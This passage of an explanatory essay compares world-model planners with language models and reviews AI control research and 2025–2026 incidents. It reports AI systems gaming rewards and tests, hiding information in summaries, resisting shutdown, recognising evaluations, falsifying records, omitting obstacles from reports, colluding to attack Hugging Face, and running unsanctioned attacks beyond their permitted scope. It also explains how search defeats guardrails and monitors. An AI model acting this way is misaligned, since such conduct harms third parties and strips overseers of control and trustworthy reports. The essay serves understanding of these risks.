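| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average, and only by a point or two. GPT-5 gained more on some tasks, crossing the frozen lake in 89% of attempts instead of 77% and solving 14% of the Sokoban puzzles instead of 6%. The models did even worse in a third condition, where the researchers told them to simulate every action before taking it.

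The models often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress. Those that called the simulator most often tended to fail, although this may be partly because they called it more on hard tasks. The models also answered questions about images, with access to a video generator that could show how a scene might change. GPT-5 never used it. Models that used it often did so to confirm a guess they had already made, and a vague request could produce a convincing video of the wrong answer.

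A world model doesn't plan by itself. MuZero and V-JEPA 2 compare many possible actions because their programmers wrote a search that does so. The language models had to choose when to simulate, what to try and how to use the result, and nobody had trained them for this. Qian and colleagues suggest having a model propose several possibilities, simulate each one and compare the results, which is much closer to an explicit planner. They also suggest rewarding models in training for using the simulator well.

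The study supports LeCun's view that a capable planner needs more than a language model with extra tools. But all nine models tested are older than the ones that did well at ARC-AGI-3, so the study can't show whether newer models have the same problem. It also didn't test Claude or Gemini.

### Learning the physical world first

One view of the path to superintelligence is that AI systems must acquire physical common sense before they can become generally intelligent. This view is central to LeCun's research. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* also argues that the variety of a system's physical experience limits how well it can handle new physical situations, and that more computation or a better design can help it approach this limit but can't raise it.

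Robots produce this experience slowly. RoboJEPA learned from 23 public collections of recordings, but these contained only 6,692 hours of video matched with the robot's actions, or about nine months of continuous activity. The Shanghai team doesn't expect the amount of robot data to match what is on the internet in the foreseeable future, so it turns to ordinary video. Dreamer 4 gives some reason to think this could work, since it needed the matching actions for only a small part of its recordings.

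The physical world also keeps changing. A language model can still explain quantum mechanics years after its training ended, but a factory's machines wear out. The failures that matter most may also be so rare that no recording includes them. Progress on this route depends partly on how fast people can build robots, let them make mistakes and repair the damage, so superintelligence could take a long time even if researchers already had the right architecture.

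### Reaching superintelligence through AI research

The other route starts with software. An AI system that could do AI research, even without knowing how to do physical tasks, might help build a better system, which would in turn be better at research. Zhu treats the digital world as a kind of world with its own environments, and an agent in it has to predict what happens when it edits a file, runs a program or changes how a model trains.

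This is often easier than predicting what happens in a kitchen, because the agent can copy a program, change the copy, run it and delete it if the change fails. Qian and colleagues could simulate their tasks exactly only because the tasks were digital, and such simulation is routine in software. But an agent can't quickly test an idea that requires training a large new model for several weeks, so it must still predict which experiments are worth running.

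AI companies report rapid progress in automating their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated research intern, by which it means a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

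AI could write most of a research team's code without doing most of the research. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The team now needs 60 + 4 = 64 hours for work that used to take 100, so it works about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the team would be only about 1.7 times as fast until AI also shortened the rest of the work, such as choosing questions, waiting for experiments and deciding what the results mean.

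People still do much of that work. OpenAI says people set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), someone still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this would happen, but the agents failed at judging and developing ideas, which faster coding doesn't fix.

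Gains in coding can also shrink before they reach the finished product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that bottlenecks elsewhere limit what better AI can achieve.

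The process would sustain itself only if each improvement in AI caused another at least as large. Suppose AI first makes research 10% faster, and each gain leads to another half as large. The gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to only 20 percentage points. If each gain leads to another 90% as large, they add up to 100 points. If each leads to another at least as large, the total keeps growing until something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits it.

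Nobody has measured this ratio, but a strongly self-reinforcing process should make overall progress accelerate. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear acceleration in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that AI improving itself "is starting to happen across the industry". He may be right that AI now contributes to its own development. The available figures don't show self-improvement that could continue without people, though they might not reveal it in its first months.

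### What LeCun and his critics can still claim

LeCun can fairly say that most problems of acting in the physical world remain unsolved. A language model can answer research-level questions in mathematics, but robots that plan with JEPA are still learning basic tasks such as picking up cups. In direct comparisons in Minecraft and on robot arms, explicit world models have done better than systems that imitate people or other robots. A system that was excellent at programming but couldn't do physical work wouldn't count as superintelligent.

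LeCun's critics can answer that he underestimated how quickly language models would improve at exploration and long tasks. They can also question whether AI has to learn to model the physical world first. AI research relies heavily on coding and mathematics, the two exceptions he allows. If language models become good enough at research, they might design the physical world models that he says are missing, in which case people would not have to build explicit world models before AI could advance.

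This possibility depends on AI systems learning to judge what to try and whether a result is any good, which is still the part of research they do worst. Until they can do this reliably, people will have to guide them, and LeCun's architecture may mature before then. Some of what worries Carlsmith doesn't require physical skill, since an AI system can do a great deal of hacking, persuasion and scientific research through a computer. A system could therefore become difficult to control before it meets the definition of superintelligence.

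## Whether an explicit planner is easier or harder to control

An explicit planner keeps its objective, world model and search separate, whereas training mixes whatever goals and predictions a language model has into the same billions of parameters. LeCun thinks the separation will make his machines easy to control. His critics reply that engineers may write the wrong objective, and that a powerful search is good at finding plans that exploit the mistake.

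### What engineers can inspect and change

When the delivery robot ruined parcels in the rain, the engineer couldn't tell from its behaviour whether the mistake was in its world model or its objective, but could have told from an explicit planner's log. If the log shows the robot predicted one ruined parcel in five and took the courtyard anyway, the mistake is in the objective, and the engineer can add the missing 20-point penalty, which applies from the next plan onwards. If the robot had learned the route as a habit, the engineer would have to retrain it, which might also change other habits.

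An explicit planner also makes its plan before the robot moves, so people or another program can examine the predicted results and block the plan. A separate system such as Scientist AI could check the plan. Once the robot starts moving, its operators can compare what happens with the predicted results and stop the robot if they differ.

Steven Byrnes, who has criticised LeCun's plans for safety at length, agrees that the separation is useful. Even if nobody can interpret the numbers inside the world model or the critic, engineers know where each component is, what it does and how training changes it. This gives them ways to intervene that they wouldn't have with an undivided network.

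The benefit depends on each part continuing to perform its own function. If engineers let training adjust the world model to lower the planner's predicted costs, the model can learn to predict that everything will go well. A world model like MuZero's, which learns only what helps it predict scores and good moves, may contain no information about a danger that the score doesn't measure.

### Proving that a system is safe

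In 2024 David Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and others proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, in which developers would prove that a system's behaviour is acceptable instead of only testing it. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

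Suppose an AI system controls the gate of a reservoir. According to the world model, rain raises the water by at most 5 cm an hour, and an open gate lowers it by 8 cm an hour. The specification is that the water must never rise above 500 cm. The system reads the level every hour and opens the gate for the next hour whenever the reading is 490 cm or more.

If the reading is below 490 cm, the water will be below 495 cm an hour later. If the reading is between 490 and 495 cm, the gate opens and the water falls by at least 3 cm. So water that starts below 495 cm never rises above it. These two calculations cover every sequence of wet and dry hours, including those that no test would have included.

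The reservoir can still flood even if the proof is valid. The world model might be wrong about rain, and a storm could raise the water from 489 cm to 509 cm in an hour. The system could also meet the specification but flood houses downstream when it opens the gate, because the specification doesn't mention them.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme to build tools for this kind of proof, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and ends in 2027. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should only be deployed through a verifying "gatekeeper".

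AI then improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the agency cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme, because he expected general-purpose systems to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the proof tools.

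ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that this hope had proved false. A gatekeeper does little to protect people from a system that anyone can run without one. Ammann took over from Dalrymple as the programme's director. In *Safeguarded AI*, its revised plan of May 2026, she says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

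One planned demonstration is a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Software is a promising place to start because its code determines much of what it does, whereas nobody can write equations for how a hospital's staff will respond to a robot. The programme may well make important software safer, but it has moved away from its original aim of controlling powerful AI in general.

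Ammann expects AI systems to do most of the work of finding proofs, leaving people mainly to check the specifications and the assumptions behind them. In the reservoir example, an AI system could find the 495 cm limit, but a person would still have to think of the houses downstream.

### What LeCun's cost function would reward

Byrnes argued in 2023 that LeCun hadn't solved the equivalent problem for his own design. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests that the intrinsic cost could include something like hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes pointed out that each would give a machine a reason to become independent of people:

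- Hunger would be a cost for a low battery. People might refuse to recharge the robot, so it could lower its expected cost by manipulating them or by securing its own source of power.
- Pain would be a cost for damage. People might damage the robot or fail to protect it, so it would benefit from having control over them.
- Curiosity would reward new experiences. People might not provide enough of them, so the robot would benefit from being able to explore without permission.

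These are instrumental goals, and removing the three terms wouldn't remove all of them. Byrnes thinks that a system may need curiosity in order to learn, and that useful aims, such as designing a better solar cell, create similar incentives. Keeping the robot charged and undamaged might not be enough to make it cooperate either. People who are treated well usually cooperate partly because they care about others and respect rules, and a robot would need its own reasons to do so.

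LeCun's paper suggests some reasons of this kind. The robot could find human company and praise rewarding, and people's pain unpleasant. But the paper describes these terms in only a few phrases and doesn't explain how to calculate them.

Byrnes tried to fill in the details. Suppose people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate the people in each frame from 1 to 10 on how happy they are, whether they are praising the robot and whether they are in pain. Engineers train a network to reproduce these ratings, freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. The planner might then get excellent ratings by strapping people into beds and giving them a constant supply of heroin. It might also play itself films of happy people, edited until the network gave them abnormally high ratings, and anyone who tried to turn off the films would become an obstacle.

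In both cases, the network has to rate situations very different from those that people rated. The trainable critic has the same problem when it scores an unfamiliar plan. Better ratings would help, but the planner would still search for plans with high scores, including those scored highly by mistake.

One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's abstract description of the situation as input, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the ratings more reliable, but people would then have to label descriptions that they may not understand. The world model also keeps learning, while the intrinsic cost must never change. If a number in the description represents human distress when engineers freeze the cost, but later comes to represent something else, the cost will still treat it as distress.

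Roman Leventov replied that a modified version of LeCun's design might be possible to align. He proposed an "altruism controller" that would record how much each part of the cost function usually contributes to a robot's plans. For example, saving power might normally be the main factor in how the robot moves its arm, while human happiness is the main factor in how it spends the day. If saving power or gaining resources suddenly dominated its plan for the day, the controller would make the robot plan again.

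This proposal takes advantage of the explicit design, which lets engineers see how much each term contributes to a plan's score. But it wouldn't catch the edited-films plan, which would look unusually altruistic. Leventov also suggested training parts of the critic to judge plans by the standards of ethics, science and other disciplines. Byrnes answered that he had no idea what code would do this. Leventov himself said the design wasn't provably safe and would need an enormous amount of new science.

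LeCun doesn't appear to have answered Byrnes directly. In a forum post, *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable*, one user complains that he hasn't responded to any criticism of his plan, though this is only that user's impression. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) again presented the approach as a way to make AI "steerable and safe". His comparison with aircraft suggests that he expects engineers to improve the cost function through experience. Byrnes thinks this is the wrong order, because researchers could publish a working design for a very capable planner before anyone knew how to give it a safe objective.

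### How a search finds a guardrail's mistakes

Suppose a guardrail misses only 1 harmful plan in 10,000. A planner may consider thousands of candidate plans before each action, so the guardrail has many chances to fail. If its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of n harmful candidates gets through is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

| Harmful candidates | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
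| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% |

These numbers are realistic for a planner. Meta's V-JEPA 2 evaluates 8,000 candidate movements for each step, and took 18 steps to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. If a tenth of the candidates were harmful, the guardrail would have to check 14,400 harmful movements during the task and would have a 76% chance of missing at least one.

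The planner will choose a harmful plan that gets past the guardrail only if it scores better than the safe plans. Harmful plans sometimes do score better. For example, the false message that the software company's program sent to the hospital had the highest chance of winning a renewal.

Assuming that the guardrail's misses are independent can make the risk look too high or too low. If 10,000 candidate plans are almost identical, the guardrail may judge them all correctly for the same reason. But LeCun's planner adjusts its actions to lower the total cost, including the guardrail's penalty, rather than trying plans at random. It can lower that penalty by making the plan safer, or by changing the plan until the guardrail wrongly rates it as safe.

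A longer search can also make a learned score less trustworthy. Suppose every available plan has a true score of 10, where lower is better, and the critic's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the best estimate will appear to score about 8.5 on average in a search of 10 plans, about 7.5 in a search of 100 and about 6.1 in a search of 10,000. Real plans differ in quality, so a longer search also finds better ones, but it still tends to favour plans that the critic overrates.

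Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping the guardrail out of the search and showing it only the final plan. If the guardrail rejects that plan, the robot stops and calls for help. Even if the robot produced ten harmful final plans a day, it would take almost three years to reach a 63% chance of a miss. The guardrail would also reject 9,999 harmful plans on average before its first miss, so the engineers would have plenty of warning that something was wrong with the objective. But they would have to put up with a robot that often stops, and a company might be tempted to let the robot search for another plan by itself.

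A planner also doesn't have to choose the plan with the highest score. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, which chooses at random among the higher-scoring plans from a source that people already trust. Suppose human workers would choose a disastrous plan once in a million decisions. A system that picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of the plans they might choose can make disaster at most ten times as likely, or 1 in 100,000, however wrong the scores are. Picking from the top thousandth raises that limit to 1 in 1,000, so being more selective weakens the protection.

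### Shorter horizons

Limiting a planner's horizon makes it less likely to choose some harmful plans, such as disabling the off switch, but can also stop it from doing useful work whose benefits take time to appear.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train agents that avoids part of this trade-off. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it:

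r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

MONA rewards an action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval:

r₀ + approval

The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, without waiting to see what it leads to. The agent can therefore learn to take the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer thinks the step is a good idea.

The Google DeepMind researchers tested this in a simple simulated world where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each step. A camera is supposed to end the task after one box, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. Suppose pushing in one box takes 10 steps and scores 0.9, while blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 30 steps and scores 1.7. An agent that looks far enough ahead will block the camera. Under MONA, the agent gets no approval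 for blocking it and loses 0.01 points for the step.

The agents behaved as this reasoning predicts. Those with long horizons learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box. When the researchers made the overseer's judgements less accurate, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but at some horizons they still did well without cheating.

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests, so its programs passed them but did badly on tests it hadn't written. With MONA, it got lower scores on its own tests but wrote better programs.

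In the other experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject each one. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality made no difference to its decisions.

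The method failed when approval depended on results. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and each summary was rewarded according to how well that decision turned out. The model then learned to pass the applicant's nationality on to the copy. For the method to work, the overseer has to judge whether an action looks sensible, not whether it worked.

In LeCun's design, a short search doesn't guarantee a short horizon. A planner that searches only one step ahead but adds the critic's estimate of later costs could still learn to block the camera. To get MONA's protection, engineers would have to replace that estimate with an overseer's judgement.

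MONA can't stop cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could have written a program that contained the expected answers instead of computing them. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. MONA would also make some excellent plans hard to learn. An overseer would probably not have approved AlphaGo's move 37, for example, which baffled experts before it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. Their language-model experiments had only two steps, so they support the principle but don't establish how well MONA works on long projects.

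### When the world model is wrong

All of these safeguards except MONA's approval depend heavily on the planner's predictions, and high average accuracy isn't enough to make the safeguards reliable. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a search can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. For example, a robot may lose track of an obstacle that has moved out of sight, predict that the path is clear and move too fast to stop. The survey also covers attacks that manipulate the data or observations a world model relies on.

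Programs that act on computers have the same problem. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studies world models that predict what a computer command will do, which an agent could use to check a command before running it. In one example, a script is supposed to delete a folder called "bin" inside a project. The world model assumes that a setting contains the project's location, as it does on some systems. On the agent's computer the setting is empty, so the command deletes the contents of the system's own "bin" folder, which holds essential programs.

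Researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model on 700 short scripts they had designed to be hard to predict. The table shows how often each model predicted a script's exact output.

| What makes the script hard to predict | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| It depends on the computer or network around it | 5% | 11% |
| It produces very long output | 25% | 16% |
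| It involves chance or timing | 31% | 9% |
| It uses commands that differ between versions | 41% | 9% |
| It may take a long time to run | 48% | 31% |
| It resembles familiar code but works differently | 91% | 31% |
| It contains instructions meant to mislead the model | 96% | 55% |

The paper's headline figure, a failure rate of up to 95%, comes from the first row. A prediction counted as wrong even if the error was harmless, so the figure doesn't mean that 95% of attacks would do damage. Both models were much better at predicting the exit code, a number that shows whether a script reported success or an error. They got it right 91% and 77% of the time.

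But their mistakes tended to be optimistic. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code correctly for 97% of the scripts that finished successfully, but for only 49% of the 75 that ran out of time or memory. For Code World Model, the figures were 88% and 1%. In a further test, both models underestimated scripts' running times in 95% of cases. A guardrail that relied on these predictions would tend to approve commands it should block.

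Better training could fix some of these errors. Qwen-AgentWorld did much better than Code World Model on misleading code, which somewhat supports LeCun's expectation that guardrails will improve with better world models. Other errors are unavoidable, because no program can predict how long every other program will run, and no model can reliably predict whether a setting exists on a particular computer without that information. Before running a command, an agent could check the setting or try the command in a disposable copy of the system.

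An attacker has to find only one error that matters. They could write a script that does harm only under conditions the world model wrongly predicts won't occur. Imgrund and colleagues generated all their test scripts with a free language model, so looking for such errors costs little.

These results are also a reason not to let a guardrail share the planner's world model. If the planner fails to predict that a command will delete essential programs, a guardrail that uses the same model will make the same mistake. A guardrail with its own model may make that mistake too, but is less likely to if its model learned from different data.

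### Whether people can read the plan

People can check a plan only if they understand it. V-JEPA 2 represents each predicted state with hundreds of thousands of numbers, and the upper levels of LeCun's hierarchical planner would use even more abstract descriptions. The system would store a step such as "the ingredients are properly mixed" as numbers, not words. Engineers could train a second network to turn these numbers into pictures. But the world model is meant to leave out details it can't predict, so the second network would have to invent them. Wang and colleagues warn that abstract descriptions can compress information about hazards or make it difficult to audit.

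A person or another AI system can check a language model's written reasoning for signs of a harmful plan, but the model may not act for the reasons it writes down. Researchers have found that AI systems can sometimes hide their intentions from their monitors. OpenAI says written reasoning became less reliable for monitoring in GPT-6 Astra.

An explicit planner has the opposite weakness. Its actions come from the plan in its log, at least when it plans in full, but people may not be able to read that plan. They can still measure particular things in it, such as the predicted distance to the nearest person. These measurements work well for dangers that engineers have thought of, but much less well for a strategy they haven't imagined.

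A planner can also use descriptions that people can read. The world models that Imgrund and colleagues tested predict the results of commands in text, so a person can read what an agent expects each command to do. Text suits work on a computer. For a robot, developers could use a world model that predicts images, but they would give up JEPA's speed, which comes largely from leaving out the details that would let a person see what the robot is about to do.

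## What the tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about loss of control

The evidence about loss of control comes from language models and the agents that companies build on them, because nobody has yet built an explicit planner that could do much against its operators' wishes.

### What experiments had found by mid-2025

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI systems released up to mid-2025. They went through published accounts of how people could lose control of an AI system, listed eight properties that these accounts rely on, and judged how well each study tested for them.

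Three of the researchers independently scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold in real use. Each score was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and they settled disagreements by majority vote. The evidence counted as speculative if any score was "insufficient". If most scores were "reasonable", the property counted as highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on the study's result. If most were "caution", it counted as only weakly plausible or weakly implausible. Some studies tested several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all.

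| Property | Results for | Results against | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself to other computers) | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralization | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a badly specified reward) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
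| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Their overall verdict on loss of control is also "weakly plausible". The term describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

The studies' main weakness was realism. None scored "reasonable" on whether its result would hold in real use. In one test of self-preservation, researchers put 16 models into invented crises where a harmful act was the only way to keep their goal. Models resisted being shut down, but they may have been playing a role or solving a puzzle. In a study of reward hacking, researchers trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, and some models went on to rewrite their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This resembles the tampering that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne predicted. The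 tampering happened in fewer than 1% of attempts, but further training didn't eliminate it.

Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly by how influential they were, which favours striking results, so the evidence may be even weaker than it looks. But realistic tests of the worst behaviours would be dangerous, so the evidence for those behaviours might stay weak even if the danger were real.

Situational awareness was the only property that the evidence counted against. The most rigorous study in the review, by Phuong and colleagues, found that models failed tasks requiring them to understand their own circumstances. Studies suggesting that models do have situational awareness had trouble ruling out memorization, since a model may recognise a public test only because the test was in its training data. A stricter scoring standard would have changed the verdict to "highly implausible", and a more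 generous one could have changed it to "weakly plausible". Strategic awareness depends on situational awareness, for which the evidence has changed a great deal since mid-2025.

### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that somebody is testing it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without writing it down.

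Test results are harder to interpret when an agent can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions in 20% of real tasks and of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 2% of tests it does recognise. If it recognises one test in five, researchers will measure a rate of 16.4%. If a later version recognises four in five, they will measure 5.6%, and the agent will seem much safer although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

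Tests can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. An agent that recognises a simulation may attack a simulated company because it has worked out that no real company will suffer. Evaluation awareness therefore shows that an agent's world model distinguishes tests from real use, and that its behaviour in one may be a poor guide to its behaviour in the other. It doesn't show that the agent is hiding bad intentions.

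### The attack on Hugging Face

Part of this problem doesn't apply to an incident in July 2026, because the target was real. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Agents were told that getting the flag any other way would count as failing. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken in the intended way, so many agents had a task they couldn't complete within the rules.

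OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its private databases and code. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

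The agents seem to have mainly been trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. METR classified the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most agents had several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
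| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't submit the flags, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would examine how they got them. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags. Instead, they attacked another company to learn how to get past the check.

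The agents knew that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. METR searched all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it had and found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

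The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. About 7% succeeded in places, though METR found only small trials. Their stated aim was nearly always to fool the automated scorer, and METR found only rare, weak signs that they aimed to deceive people.

Most of the agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, apparently because something outside the group shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. This would probably count as a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. OpenAI says agents went on to break into more of its own systems over the following week. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

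METR's account is limited by its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read, so they used the model to analyse most of it. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR noticed no deliberate deception but can't rule it out, and it didn't check the classification of motives in detail.

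### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the model a security task with a limited scope in a simulation and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) that nobody had asked for.

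| Model | Runs with a completed attack outside the permitted scope |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra created false identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting the task to a list of local systems, but the model still occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. AISI considers the main limitation of these results to be that the model may have recognised the simulation.

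The percentages also depend on both willingness and ability. If GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted the attack as often as Astra but succeeded about a fifth as often, the results would have been much the same. The models differed greatly in ability on a later test. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours.

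AISI had asked for this takeover, so the December result is evidence of planning and skill but not of disobedience. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. Differences in skill probably don't explain the whole pattern in the September tests, though, because Astra also carried out other kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than its predecessors.

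In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's results and the earlier one can both be right, because a model might follow its instructions more closely in everyday programming and still be more dangerous in a cybersecurity task where an attack looks useful. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its tests can show.

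In late September, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of the next version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said this was because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. However, it was better at persisting when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from doing things nobody had authorised.

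On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline during training had found a way to consult a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports.

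### Bad sandboxes or planners that overstep

LeCun thinks these incidents show little about how dangerous AI itself is. He told Fortune that they were "totally preventable" and that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain an agent's actions.

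He has a good case about the sandboxes. The OpenAI agents communicated through a shared service that was not designed to keep users apart. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests because a testing environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake. AISI has also tightened the security of its own evaluations, and said in October that more work remained.

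An AISI test in July suggests that bad sandboxes are not the whole explanation, although AISI did not set out to test this. It deliberately gave agents live internet access while they attacked a simulated network, so they had no sandbox to escape from. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI still identified 19 incidents of unsanctioned behaviour, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest Claude Mythos 5. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had provided internet access and disabled the filters. Those conditions made the attacks possible but don't explain why the agents ignored the limits in the prompt.

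LeCun's claim that the agents did what people asked is therefore wrong if "asked" refers to the agents' instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. His claim is more plausible if "asked" refers to the score the agents were trying to get. But then the agents were pursuing a proxy, which is one of the ways Carlsmith expects faulty objectives to arise.

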